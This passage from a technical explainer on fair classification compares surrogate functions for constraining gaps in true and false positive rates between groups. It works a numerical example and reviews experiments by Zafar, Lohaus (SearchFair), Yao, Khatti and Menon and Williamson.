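for positives. An accepted positive contributes 0, however high the score, and a rejected positive contributes the distance below the threshold. For the FPR, they used min(0, −t) on the negatives, which measures how far each false positive lies above the threshold.

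In the eight-score example, group A averages −0.5 and group B averages 0, so the surrogate gap is −0.5. This equals the TPR gap only by coincidence, since doubling all the scores would move the surrogate gap to −1 without changing any decision.

Zafar and colleagues again wrote the constraint as a covariance with group membership, calculated over the whole dataset, with people of the other label counted as zeros. This formula compares the shortfall per member of each group rather than per positive, so two groups with different base rates would appear unequal even if their positives fell equally short on average. Lohaus and colleagues present a version that avoids this by using only the positives.

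The smaller of two linear functions is concave (the 2016 paper calls it convex, which does not affect the argument). The gap is then one concave function minus another, and the permitted models can again form separate pieces. Zafar and colleagues used convex-concave programming, a heuristic that solves a series of easier problems. To cap the gap A − B, the method keeps the convex term created by subtracting group B's concave average, and replaces group A's concave average with its tangent at the current parameters. It solves the resulting convex problem, draws a new tangent at the solution, and repeats. A tangent to a concave function is never below the function, so any solution to the easier problem also satisfies the original constraint. The final model depends on the starting parameters and may not be the best one.

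A covariance limit is not in percentage points, so Zafar and colleagues first trained a model without constraints and then set the limit to smaller and smaller fractions of that model's covariance. On synthetic data where the groups' FPRs started at 25 and 6 percent, the two rates converged as the fraction approached zero, while accuracy fell steadily from 85 percent.

Two further synthetic datasets show how constraints on the two error rates interact. In one, the first group had a lower FPR than the second (14 versus 30 percent) but a higher false negative rate (31 versus 12 percent), and constraining either rate also removed the gap in the other. The running example has this pattern. In the other dataset, one group was harder to classify and had more errors of both kinds. Constraining one rate could then widen the gap in the other, and constraining both brought the gaps close to zero but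 reduced accuracy much more.

### Bounding each direction separately

Another way around the subtraction is to write the TPR gap, as before, with a rejection rate: acc(A₁) + rej(B₁) − 1. If κ is a convex function that is nowhere below the step, then

U = avg(κ(f), A₁) + avg(κ(−f), B₁) − 1

is convex and at least as large as the TPR gap, so a cap on U also caps the gap in that direction. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, built such bounds for acceptance rates and extended them to equalized odds and equal opportunity. For the opposite direction, they replaced κ with a concave function δ that is nowhere above the step, which gives a lower bound, L. In the three pairs they list, δ(t) = 1 − κ(−t), so the lower bound is simply the upper bound with the groups exchanged and the sign reversed.

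| Pair | κ(t) | δ(t) | Lower bound in the example | Upper bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, t + 1) | min(t, 1) | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Square | (t + 1)² | 1 − (1 − t)² | −4.25 | 4.25 |
| Exponential | eᵗ | 1 − e⁻ᵗ | −2.11 | 5.49 |

For the hinge, κ turns group A's scores into 4, 2, 0 and 0, which average 1.5. Group B's scores enter with their signs reversed and each gives 0.5, so the upper bound is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.0. The bounds are correct, because the TPR gap of −0.5 lies between them, but useless here, because every TPR gap lies between −1 and 1.

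Different scores would not help much, because in all three pairs κ(t) exceeds δ(t) by at least 1 at every score. Each group contributes one such difference, so U always exceeds L by at least 2. Requiring both U ≤ 0.05 and L ≥ −0.05 would therefore rule out every model.

Because a limit on a bound is not a limit on the gap itself, Zhang and colleagues derived separate limits for U and L that would guarantee a chosen limit on the counted gap. They derived these from the most extreme gaps that any classifier could produce on the data. On the Adult data and a Dutch census dataset, they reported smaller gaps in acceptance rates than with either method by Zafar and colleagues. However, Lohaus and colleagues found that often no model could satisfy both limits when the desired gap was small enough to be meaningful.

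### Curves that level off

All the surrogates described so far can grow without limit as scores become more extreme. If group A's highest score increased from 3 to 30, no decision would change, but the linear gap would rise from 0 to 6.75. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) identifies points far from the threshold as a main reason unbounded surrogates misjudge the gap and give unstable results.

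The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, as the step does:

σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

In logistic regression, σ(f(x)) is the predicted probability that a person is positive, so the sigmoid gap compares the average predicted probabilities of the two groups' positives. In the example, these are about 0.56 in group A and 0.62 in group B, a gap of −0.07. This has the right sign but is far too small, because the classifier accepts everyone in group B while the sigmoid gives each of them only 0.62. Raising group A's highest score from 3 to 30 would change the sigmoid gap by just 0.01.

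A steeper sigmoid, σ(αt) with α above 1, pushes the values toward 0 and 1. With α = 5, group A averages 0.50 and group B 0.92, so the gap is −0.42. If every value is within γ of the correct 0 or 1, each group's average is off by at most γ, and the gap by at most 2γ. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) gives the bound on the gap's error as γ. This is slightly too strong, since in this example γ is 0.076 and the surrogate error is 0.078.

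Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, used the hyperbolic tangent, another curve that levels off, in the form

φ(t) = tanh(c · max(0, t)).

This function is exactly 0 for everyone the classifier rejects and rises toward 1 for those it accepts. As c grows, it approaches the step at every score. With c = 1, the gap in the example is only −0.02, because tanh is 0.46 for each of group B's positives. With c = 5, the gap is −0.49.

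The smoothed step of Khatti and colleagues starts from a ramp, min(max(0, t + ½), 1), which rises in a straight line from 0 at t = −½ to 1 at t = ½. The ramp contains two maxima, because min(s, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s). Replacing each max(0, s) with ½(s + √(s² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number, rounds off both corners and gives

r(t) = ½(t + ½ + √((t + ½)² + μ))

φ(t) = 1 − ½(1 − r(t) + √((1 − r(t))² + μ)).

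With μ = 0.01, the gap in the example is −0.45, without any extra scaling.

The log-sigmoid, which Yao and colleagues credit to Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), is log σ(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a smooth version of min(0, t). For a positive example, it is the negative of the logistic loss, so limiting the log-sigmoid gap limits the difference between the groups' average training losses on their positives. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so a few very low scores can dominate the average.

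| Surrogate | Average in A | Average in B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step (actual TPR) | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| min(0, t) | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.75 | −0.47 | −0.27 |
| Sigmoid | 0.56 | 0.62 | −0.07 |
| Sigmoid, α = 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | −0.42 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, c = 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, c = 5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.49 |
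| Smoothed step, μ = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.45 |

Of these surrogates, only the linear one gives a convex constraint on the gap, and in this example it is also the only one that shows no gap.

### The price of steepness

A steeper sigmoid σ(αt) follows the step more closely, but a very steep one is nearly as flat as the step itself except near t = 0. Its slope, α σ(αt)(1 − σ(αt)), determines how much a person with score t contributes to the constraint's gradient.

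| α | Sigmoid gap | Slope at 0 | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.42 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.033 |
| 10 | −0.49 | 2.5 | 0.066 | 0.00045 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 12.5 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |

With α = 50, the surrogate gap is almost equal to the true gap, but the gradient is so close to zero that it barely helps the program reduce the gap. Group A's two rejected positives, at −1, contribute most to the gradient when α is about 1.5. In general, a person's contribution is largest when α is about 1.5 divided by their distance to the threshold, so no single value is best for everyone. Padh and colleagues also recommend small constants for their hyperbolic tangent, because a larger c fits the step better but makes the gradient behave worse.

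The shape of the curve also determines whose scores the constraint can change. The hyperbolic tangent of Padh and colleagues has a slope of exactly zero for everyone below the threshold. In the example, the constraint therefore cannot raise the scores of group A's rejected positives. It can close the gap only by raising the scores of group A's accepted positives or lowering those of group B's, so it favors levelling down unless the training loss counteracts it. With min(0, t), the slope is zero for accepted people instead, and the constraint acts only on rejected positives. The log-sigmoid behaves similarly. Its slope is 0.73 at a score of −1 and approaches 1 for lower scores, so its gradient does not vanish for people the classifier wrongly rejects, but this also makes the function unbounded.

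Khatti and colleagues tested how much steepness matters in practice. They trained a neural network on the Adult data and a linear model on law school data, with limits on the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates. Without extra scaling, the smoothed step came close to the intended ratios, while the sigmoid was far off. With α = 50, both matched them closely, and steeper curves did not make training harder.

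The scores in these experiments were on a different scale from those in the table, which explains the apparent contradiction. Both models ended in a sigmoid, so their outputs lay between 0 and 1, and no score could be more than 1 from the threshold. An unscaled sigmoid of such a distance always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, which is why it followed the decisions so poorly. Only the product of α and the score matters, so with the same α, the surrogate varies much less across a narrow range of scores than across scores from −10 to 10. The surrogate can also become steeper during training if the model produces larger scores.

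The smoothed step may itself have had an advantage, because its slope falls off with the square of the distance from the threshold, while the sigmoid's falls off exponentially. With α = 50 and μ = 0.01, the smoothed step's slope at a score of −1 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻²⁰ for the sigmoid.

The amount of data also matters. A sigmoid with α = 50 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between scores of −0.044 and 0.044, and nearly all of its gradient comes from people in that band. Khatti and colleagues used all 26,048 training records in the Adult data at every step, so the band probably held many people from both groups. Group B in the running example has only 20 positives. If the person at −0.03 is the only one in the band, the gradient of group B's surrogate TPR depends almost entirely on that person.

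## Why a satisfied surrogate can leave the rates unequal

Training against surrogates has become the dominant approach to fair classification, according to *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026), because it scales to large datasets. But the training program only checks whether the surrogate gap is within the limit. The actual TPR gap equals the surrogate gap plus

[TPR of A − avg(φ, A₁)] − [TPR of B − avg(φ, B₁)],

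which is the surrogate error. If the surrogate misstates both groups' TPRs by the same amount, the two brackets cancel. Otherwise, the actual gap can be large even when the surrogate gap is zero, and Lohaus and colleagues showed several ways in which this happens.

### Shifting every score

The clearest failure concerns the intercept, the constant b that a model adds to every score. Write f(x) = g(x) + b. The linear gap is then

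[avg(g, A₁) + b] − [avg(g, B₁) + b] = avg(g, A₁) − avg(g, B₁),

so b cancels. It also cancels in the covariance version, where the weights zᵢ − z̄ add up to zero. Yet the intercept helps decide who ends up above the threshold. In the earlier example, group A's positives score 3, 1, −1 and −1, and group B's four positives each score 0.5. Adding the same number to all eight scores gives the following results.

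| Added to every score | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Linear gap | TPR gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −0.6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −2 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | +0.25 |
| −4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 0.6 reverses which group is at a disadvantage but leaves the linear gap at 0. Training under this constraint sets the intercept using only the training loss, which does not depend on group membership.

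Lohaus and colleagues showed the same effect on 600 artificial points, 150 for each combination of group and label. They trained a linear classifier under the linear constraint and then moved its boundary without tilting it. This changed the gap in acceptance rates but not the linear gap.

The size of the scores causes a similar problem. Dividing every score by 10 changes no decision but divides the linear gap by 10, so any set of decisions can satisfy any limit above zero if the scores are small enough. Only the training loss discourages this, because it is usually lower when the people the model classifies correctly have larger scores. Shrinking the scores doesn't help meet a limit of exactly zero, but that limit still leaves the intercept unconstrained.

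### Moving a few scores far out

A flexible model can also close the linear gap without changing any decisions. Suppose that in the running example every accepted positive scores 1 and every rejected positive scores −1. The average score is then 0.6 for group A's positives, with 40 of 50 accepted, and 0.2 for group B's, with 12 of 20 accepted. Raising the score of one accepted positive in group B from 1 to 9 brings that group's average to 0.6 as well. The linear gap is now 0, but the TPRs are still 0.8 and 0.6.

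Raising the one score does not increase the hinge loss, which is zero for any positive with a score of at least 1. Accepting four more of group B's positives would actually equalize the TPRs, but it usually means accepting some negatives too, which adds to the loss. Minimizing the loss therefore favors raising the one score if the model can do so.

A linear model usually can't change the scores of only a few people, because changing its weights affects everyone with similar features. A model with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can, because it scores a person by a weighted sum of their similarities to a set of reference people, and these similarities fall off quickly with distance. Increasing the weight on one reference person mainly raises the scores of that person and a few close neighbors.

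Lohaus and colleagues tested this by training RBF models on 1,000 people from the Adult data, varying both the limit on the linear gap and the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps the model simple. Changing the limit had no effect on the gap in acceptance rates when regularization was weak, and began to affect it only when regularization was stronger. Tightening the limit on a flexible model would therefore have shrunk the linear gap but left the gap in acceptance rates unchanged.

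The surrogate min(0, t) prevents this because scores above zero contribute nothing. Pushing one of group A's rejected positives down from −1 to −11 could still close the surrogate gap, but it would add 10 to the total hinge loss. On the artificial data, min(0, t) followed the actual gap more closely than the linear surrogate did, but it was still far off for most classifiers other than those that accepted everyone or rejected everyone.

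### Limits that no model can meet

The paired bounds of Wu, Zhang and Wu avoid both problems in principle, because the actual gap always lies between the two bounds. But the bounds are always at least 2 apart. The models whose upper bound is low enough form one convex set, those whose lower bound is high enough form another, and the two sets may not overlap.

Lohaus and colleagues tested the hinge pair on artificial data, using the limits that Wu and colleagues derived. They found no linear classifier that satisfied both constraints when the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in either direction. A difference between two shares can never exceed 1, so no classifier satisfied any limit strict enough to restrict that difference. When they allowed no gap in one direction, the problem remained infeasible until the limit in the other direction passed 1.95. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but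 it was of no practical use on these data.

### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues proposed a method, SearchFair, that uses a surrogate to push the gap in the right direction and the actual rates to decide how hard to push. It minimizes

training loss + λ × R(f) + β × (squared size of the parameters),

where R is a convex surrogate for the gap in one direction only and λ sets its weight. Because R has no absolute value and no matching bound in the other direction, the problem stays convex and always has a solution.

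The program first trains a model with λ = 0 and measures the actual gap between the groups' rates. If group A has the higher rate, R is the hinge upper bound on A − B. If group B has the higher rate, R is the negative of the lower bound, which pushes the gap the other way. The program then trains a second model with a λ large enough to reverse the gap, and in practice λ = 1 was usually enough. It then runs a binary search between these two values. At each step it trains a model at the midpoint, measures the gap, and keeps the half of the interval whose ends have gaps of opposite sign. The search might begin like this, with invented results for the running example.

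| λ | TPR gap (A − B) | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.04 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.01 | 0.625 to 0.75 |

After ten halvings the interval is less than 0.001 wide, and the program returns the model from whichever end has the smaller gap. The search trains 12 models in total.

The search works because the gap changes continuously with λ. The proof has two steps. First, the squared-size term makes the problem strongly convex, so each λ has a single best model and nearby values of λ give nearby models. The distance between the models for λ and λ′ is at most

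√(8B/m) × √|λ − λ′|,

where m measures the strength of the convexity and B is the largest absolute value that R can take. Second, a small change in the model moves only a small share of people across the threshold, provided that almost nobody has a score of exactly zero. If the gap is positive at one weight and negative at another, it must therefore be zero somewhere in between. The argument covers TPRs as well as acceptance rates, with the conditions applied to the positives.

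The proof also assumes bounded features, scores that vary continuously with the parameters, and a population whose features have a probability density. Records made up of categories and whole numbers do not strictly have one. The result is about the gap in the population, but the program measures the gap in a sample, which changes in jumps. In the running example, accepting one more positive in group B changes the gap by 0.05, so the search may pass zero without reaching it exactly. A single weight can also bring only one gap to zero, so a binary search over it does not extend to equalized odds, which involves two gaps.

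The theorem also does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that rejects everyone has no gap, so it is a valid result of the search. Lohaus and colleagues gave conditions under which a fair and accurate classifier exists for similarity-based models, but they did not show that SearchFair finds it. Roughly, the conditions require people to be more similar to others with the same label than to those with the other label, by a margin that does not depend on their group.

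### Tests on six datasets

Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with the linear surrogate on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, German credit records, US communities labeled by their rate of violent crime, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the task was to predict smiling from the other listed attributes. They trained each model with a linear kernel and with an RBF kernel, left the group attribute out of the features, set the limit on the linear gap to zero, and repeated every run ten times with different random splits. They also included the method of Cotter and colleagues, which uses surrogates only to update the model.

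The table shows the average TPR gap on test data for the four datasets where it was large without a constraint. It leaves out the Dutch and German datasets, where the unconstrained gap was at most 0.06.

| Dataset | Kernel | No constraint | Linear surrogate | SearchFair | Cotter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | linear | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | RBF | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
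| Adult | linear | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adult | RBF | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS | linear | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | RBF | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Communities | linear | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Communities | RBF | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The figures for the linear surrogate come from the version by Zafar and colleagues. The version by Donini and colleagues, which is the same constraint when the limit is zero, gave gaps within 0.09 of those figures.

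The results on CelebA with a linear kernel are the clearest evidence of surrogate error. The constraint cut the linear gap on test data from 0.52 to 0.04, as intended, but the TPR gap fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. SearchFair left the linear gap at 0.38 but nearly eliminated the TPR gap, while the share of wrong predictions rose only from 16 to 17 percent.

On COMPAS with an RBF kernel, the linear surrogate failed for a different reason. The linear gap was limited to zero in training but was 0.53 on test data, so the constraint itself did not carry over to new people. A better surrogate would not have solved that problem. With a linear kernel, the same surrogate gave a TPR gap of 0.00, but its error was 46 percent, the same as that of a classifier that gives everyone the same decision. SearchFair's error there was little better, at 45 percent.

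The same weakness appears on the Adult dataset. Under demographic parity, SearchFair's error was 24 percent with either kernel, no better than rejecting everyone. Without a constraint, the error was 18 or 19 percent. The linear surrogate and the method of Cotter and colleagues also produced near-constant classifiers with a linear kernel. Under equal opportunity, SearchFair again rejected nearly everyone with a linear kernel, but with an RBF kernel it kept the error to 20 percent and the TPR gap to 0.05.

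SearchFair's acceptance gaps never exceeded 0.07, but its TPR gaps on the communities data were 0.14 and 0.30, about the same as with the linear surrogate. Lohaus and colleagues write that SearchFair always came very close to a zero gap, which is accurate for the acceptance gaps but not for these TPR gaps. The models were trained on only 1,500 communities, so a gap near zero on the training data may have been larger on new data.

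The size of the gap also depends on how the developer chooses the other settings. In the main experiments, Lohaus and colleagues chose the kernel width and regularization strength for accuracy. When they instead picked the fairest model among those with at least 90 percent of the best accuracy, the linear surrogate matched SearchFair on most datasets. It still failed on CelebA with a linear kernel, under both criteria, and on Adult with a linear kernel under equal opportunity. Lohaus and colleagues object that this procedure makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. A developer who only wants a small gap may not care, and considering the gap when choosing among trained models takes little extra computation. But the procedure works only if one of the models has a small gap, and none did on CelebA with a linear kernel.

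### How large the surrogate error can be

A surrogate that stays between 0 and 1 allows a guarantee that the linear surrogate does not. Let γ be the most by which the surrogate differs from the correct 0 or 1 for any positive, and write p_A and p_B for the two TPRs. Group A's surrogate average is then at least (1 − γ)p_A, and group B's is at most p_B + γ(1 − p_B). Subtracting one from the other shows that the surrogate gap is at least (1 − γ)(p_A − p_B) − γ. If the constraint limits the surrogate gap to ε, it follows that

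p_A − p_B ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the TPR gap can be at most 0.105. Reducing γ to 0.01 lowers the maximum to 0.061.

Yao and colleagues state a stronger bound, ε/2 + γ, which does not hold for the sigmoid. On the eight unshifted scores with α = 5, the sigmoid gap is 0.42 in size and γ is 0.076, so their formula gives a maximum TPR gap of 0.29, but the actual gap is 0.5. The proof assumes that a rejected person's surrogate value is the negative of the value for an accepted person at the same distance from the threshold. This holds for a curve that runs from −1 to 1, but the sigmoid runs from 0 to 1. Rescaling the sigmoid to fit the proof changes the bound to ε + 2γ, which is correct and slightly looser than the one above.

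Requiring every score to be far from the threshold is unrealistic, so Yao and colleagues also allow k exceptions. These add at most

(k/2) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

to the bound, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in the two averages. For the TPRs in the running example, these numbers are 50 and 20, so each exception adds up to 0.035. Counting group by group gives a finer figure. A sigmoid is never off by more than ½, so an exception in group A can add at most 0.01 and one in group B at most 0.025. For a fixed total, the formula gives the lowest value when n_A = n_B, which Yao and colleagues take as an argument for balancing the groups before training. They did so by duplicating people from the smaller group or dropping people from the larger one. This reduced the gap in their experiments but sometimes lowered accuracy.

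*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) replaces the count of exceptions with an assumption about how densely the scores lie near the threshold. For a smoothed penalty on gaps between subgroups, it bounds the error from smoothing the decisions by

4Lτ ln 2 + 2e^(−δ/τ),

where τ plays the role of 1/α. The formula fits a simple reading in which L caps the density of scores within a distance δ of the threshold. If L is 1, at most 1 percent of a group falls in any band of width 0.01 there. With α = 50 and δ = 0.2, the bound is then about 0.055, nearly all of it due to people close to the threshold. Doubling α would halve it. The result is for a simplified version of the penalty, not for the loss that the paper uses in training.

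### Very large scores and two proposed remedies

No such bound exists for an unbounded surrogate, since one person's score can contribute any amount. Yao and colleagues checked how common extreme scores are by training logistic regressions on three datasets. Outliers made up 7.6 percent of the test scores on Adult, 5.1 percent on COMPAS and 0.8 percent on Bank Marketing, where the task is to predict whether a bank's client will open a term deposit. Almost all of them were on the accepted side. A group with more of these outliers has a higher average score, even if the classifier accepts no larger share of that group.

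The bound with k exceptions is also cited as a reason to deal with extreme scores, but this misreads it, because the k exceptions are people whose scores are close to the threshold. A very large score causes almost no error when the surrogate is a sigmoid.

Their first remedy is the scaled sigmoid σ(αt), with α chosen from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to the gap on validation data. Their second, which they call a balanced surrogate, works with any φ. It multiplies group B's average by a factor r so that the surrogate gap equals the actual gap for the current model:

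r = [avg(φ, A) − actual gap] / avg(φ, B).

For the eight unshifted scores and the linear surrogate, both averages are 0.5 and the actual gap is −0.5, so r = (0.5 + 0.5)/0.5 = 2. The corrected surrogate gap is then 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, which equals the actual gap. Training changes the scores, so the program recalculates r and trains again until r settles. To prevent oscillation, it sets each new r to 90 percent of the latest calculated value plus 10 percent of the previous r. The correction also partly fixes the intercept problem, because adding b to every score now changes the linear gap by (1 − r)b.

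Yao and colleagues tested both remedies on linear classifiers with a penalty on the gap in acceptance rates. These are the average gaps on test data.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.281 |
| Linear | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Linear, balanced | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sigmoid, balanced | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
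| Scaled sigmoid | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| Scaled sigmoid, balanced | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.029 |

The scaled sigmoid had a smaller gap than the linear surrogate on every dataset, but the difference was large compared with the variation between runs only on Adult. On Bank Marketing, the standard deviations (0.041 and 0.031) were larger than the difference. Accuracy was also 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points lower with the scaled sigmoid, so a stronger effective penalty may explain part of the improvement.

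Balancing reduced the gap in eight of nine tests with unbounded surrogates (linear, hinge and log-sigmoid) and left it unchanged in the ninth. With the two bounded surrogates, balancing increased the gap in three of six tests. This makes sense if balancing mainly corrects surrogate error, which is smaller for bounded surrogates.

The linear surrogate also did much better here than on CelebA, removing at least two-thirds of the original gap on all three datasets. It can be a reasonable choice for a simple model, but a developer can't tell from the surrogate gap whether it has worked.

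### Limits requested and limits achieved

Yao and colleagues used penalties, so their experiments do not show whether a model that satisfies a stated limit on the surrogate also satisfies that limit in its decisions. Khatti and colleagues (2025) tested this by requiring the lower of two groups' acceptance rates to be at least δ times the higher, using a surrogate for both rates. After training, they plotted the ratio of the model's actual acceptance rates against δ. They did this for the sigmoid and for their smoothed step, with and without multiplying the distance to the threshold by 50.

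The constraints began to matter only at about the ratio of the groups' base rates in the training data, which is 0.36 for Adult and 0.78 for the law school data. Each plot is therefore informative only above that level, and there only the unscaled sigmoid missed the requested ratio by a wide margin. In the runs at δ = 0.8 with no other constraint, the surrogate and counted versions of the constraint differed by at most 0.0003.

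With outputs between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the unscaled sigmoid stays between 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio of any two group averages is then at least 0.38/0.62, or about 0.61, so requiring a ratio of at least 0.6 excludes no model. Suppose the classifier in the running example outputs 1 for everyone it accepts and 0 for everyone it rejects. The sigmoid averages would be 0.50 in group A and 0.43 in group B, a ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. The actual acceptance rates are 0.5 and 0.2, a ratio of 0.4. Multiplying the sigmoid's input by 50 brings the surrogate ratio to 0.4 as well.

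Khatti and colleagues also limited the covariance, which is equivalent to using the linear surrogate. Tightening the limit raised the ratio, but there was no simple way to tell in advance which limit would give a ratio of, say, 0.8. A penalty was even harder to tune. On the law school data, increasing the penalty's weight did not always reduce the gap, and they attribute this to the optimization becoming more difficult.

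These models complied without rejecting everyone. On Adult, with δ = 0.9, accuracy was 80.8 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for a classifier that rejects everyone. The comparison with SearchFair is inexact because Khatti and colleagues gave their network the person's sex and more of the other features. On the law school data, the constrained model's accuracy was 89.9 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for accepting everyone.

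The results on Adult changed when Khatti and colleagues added a second constraint, which they call "equal impact" but do not define. With both constraints set to 0.8, accuracy was 69.3 percent for men and 88.8 percent for women, nearly the same as the 69.1 and 88.8 percent obtained by rejecting everyone. They present this as meeting two criteria at once, but the network probably met them by accepting almost nobody. An accurate surrogate guarantees that the rates are as close as requested, but not that the classifier is useful.

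The closer approximation also took longer to train on Adult, where an average run on a laptop took 149 minutes with the covariance, 217 with the sigmoid and 380 with the smoothed step. On the smaller law school data, all three took about 11 minutes. The main results are for training data, though Khatti and colleagues report similar results for test data.

These experiments all concern acceptance rates. The formulas also apply to TPR and FPR because, as Yaghini and colleagues observe, equalized odds differs from demographic parity only in also conditioning on the true label. The same mismatch between surrogate and decisions can therefore occur. If the running example's classifier gives the same extreme outputs, its TPRs of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to sigmoid averages of 0.573 and 0.524. The surrogate gap of 0.049 narrowly satisfies a limit of 0.05, but the actual gap is 0.2.

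Constraints on error rates may well reduce accuracy less than demographic parity does. In the Adult training data, 31 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women are positives, so a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity but satisfy equal opportunity.

A constraint on the TPR or FPR also uses less data than one on the acceptance rate. The Adult training set of Khatti and colleagues contains 8,612 women, all of whom count toward the women's acceptance rate. Only the 963 positives count toward their TPR, and the other 7,649 count toward their FPR. A steep surrogate gets most of its gradient from people near the threshold, and a constraint on the women's TPR may include far fewer such people than the constraints in these experiments did.

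## When minimizing a surrogate finds the best fair classifier

The experiments on surrogate error do not show how much of a remaining gap comes from the surrogate and how much from a simple model or a small sample. To isolate the surrogate's effect, statisticians assume that the developer knows the whole population and has a model that can give any person any score. A surrogate is Fisher consistent if minimizing it under these conditions leads to the same decisions as minimizing the counted objective it replaces. If a surrogate is not Fisher consistent, more data will not correct the decisions it leads to.

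### Ordinary classification

Let η(x) be the probability that a person with features x is positive, and suppose that a false positive has loss c and a false negative has loss 1 − c. Accepting the person has an expected loss of (1 − η(x))c and rejecting them has an expected loss of η(x)(1 − c), so the best classifier accepts everyone with η(x) > c. If both errors have the same loss, the threshold is 0.5.

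Training replaces these costs with a loss L₊(t) for a positive with score t and a loss L₋(t) for a negative. The expected loss for one person is η L₊(t) + (1 − η) L₋(t). If this curve is convex and slopes downward at t = 0, its lowest point lies at a positive score, and the classifier accepts the person. If it slopes upward there, the classifier rejects them. The slope at zero therefore decides the matter, and it should change sign exactly at η = c. For convex losses with a derivative at zero, Scott proved in 2012 that a loss is Fisher consistent if and only if

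L₊′(0) < 0, L₋′(0) > 0 and c L₊′(0) + (1 − c) L₋′(0) = 0.

The logistic loss has slopes of −0.5 and 0.5, so it meets the condition only when the costs are equal. If a false negative costs four times as much as a false positive (c = 0.2), the developer can multiply the loss on positives by 0.8 and the loss on negatives by 0.2. The slopes become −0.4 and 0.1, which meet the condition because 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.

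### The best classifier for a fixed trade-off

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, derived the best classifier for a developer who trades errors against a gap between groups at a fixed rate. For TPRs, their objective is, up to a constant,

average cost of errors + λ[(1 − q)s × TPR of A − q(1 − s) × TPR of B],

where s is group A's share of all positives, λ is the fairness weight and q is a balance parameter. Setting q = s turns the bracket into s(1 − s) times the TPR gap (A − B).

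To find the best decision for one person, compare what accepting them does to each term. It lowers the expected cost of errors in proportion to η − c. It also raises one group's TPR if the person is positive. With π for the share of positives in the population and h(x) for the probability that a positive with features x belongs to group A, the fairness term rises in proportion to (λ/π)η(h − q). The best classifier accepts the person if the benefit is larger, which means

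η(x) × [1 − (λ/π)(h(x) − q)] > c.

If group membership is an input to the model, h is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, so each group has one fixed threshold. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, states this case separately. Suppose that false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, that 35 percent of people are positives (π = 0.35), that each group supplies half of the positives (q = 0.5), and that λ = 0.07. Then λ/π = 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 in group A and 0.5/1.1 = 0.455 in group B.

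If the model does not see group membership, the threshold depends on how strongly the person's other features suggest one group.

| Probability h that a positive with these features is in group A | Threshold on η |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 |
| 0.8 | 0.532 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.472 |
| 0 | 0.455 |

A member of group B whose record resembles those of group A's positives therefore faces a stricter threshold than other members of group B, even though the constraint is meant to help group B.

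In the running example, 35 percent of people are also positives, but 50 of the 70 positives are in group A. Setting q = 5/7 with the same weight gives thresholds of 0.530 in group A and 0.438 in group B. The threshold moves further in group B because each positive there has a larger effect on the group's TPR. In both versions the classifier becomes stricter with group A and more lenient with group B, so the best solution to this objective involves some levelling down.

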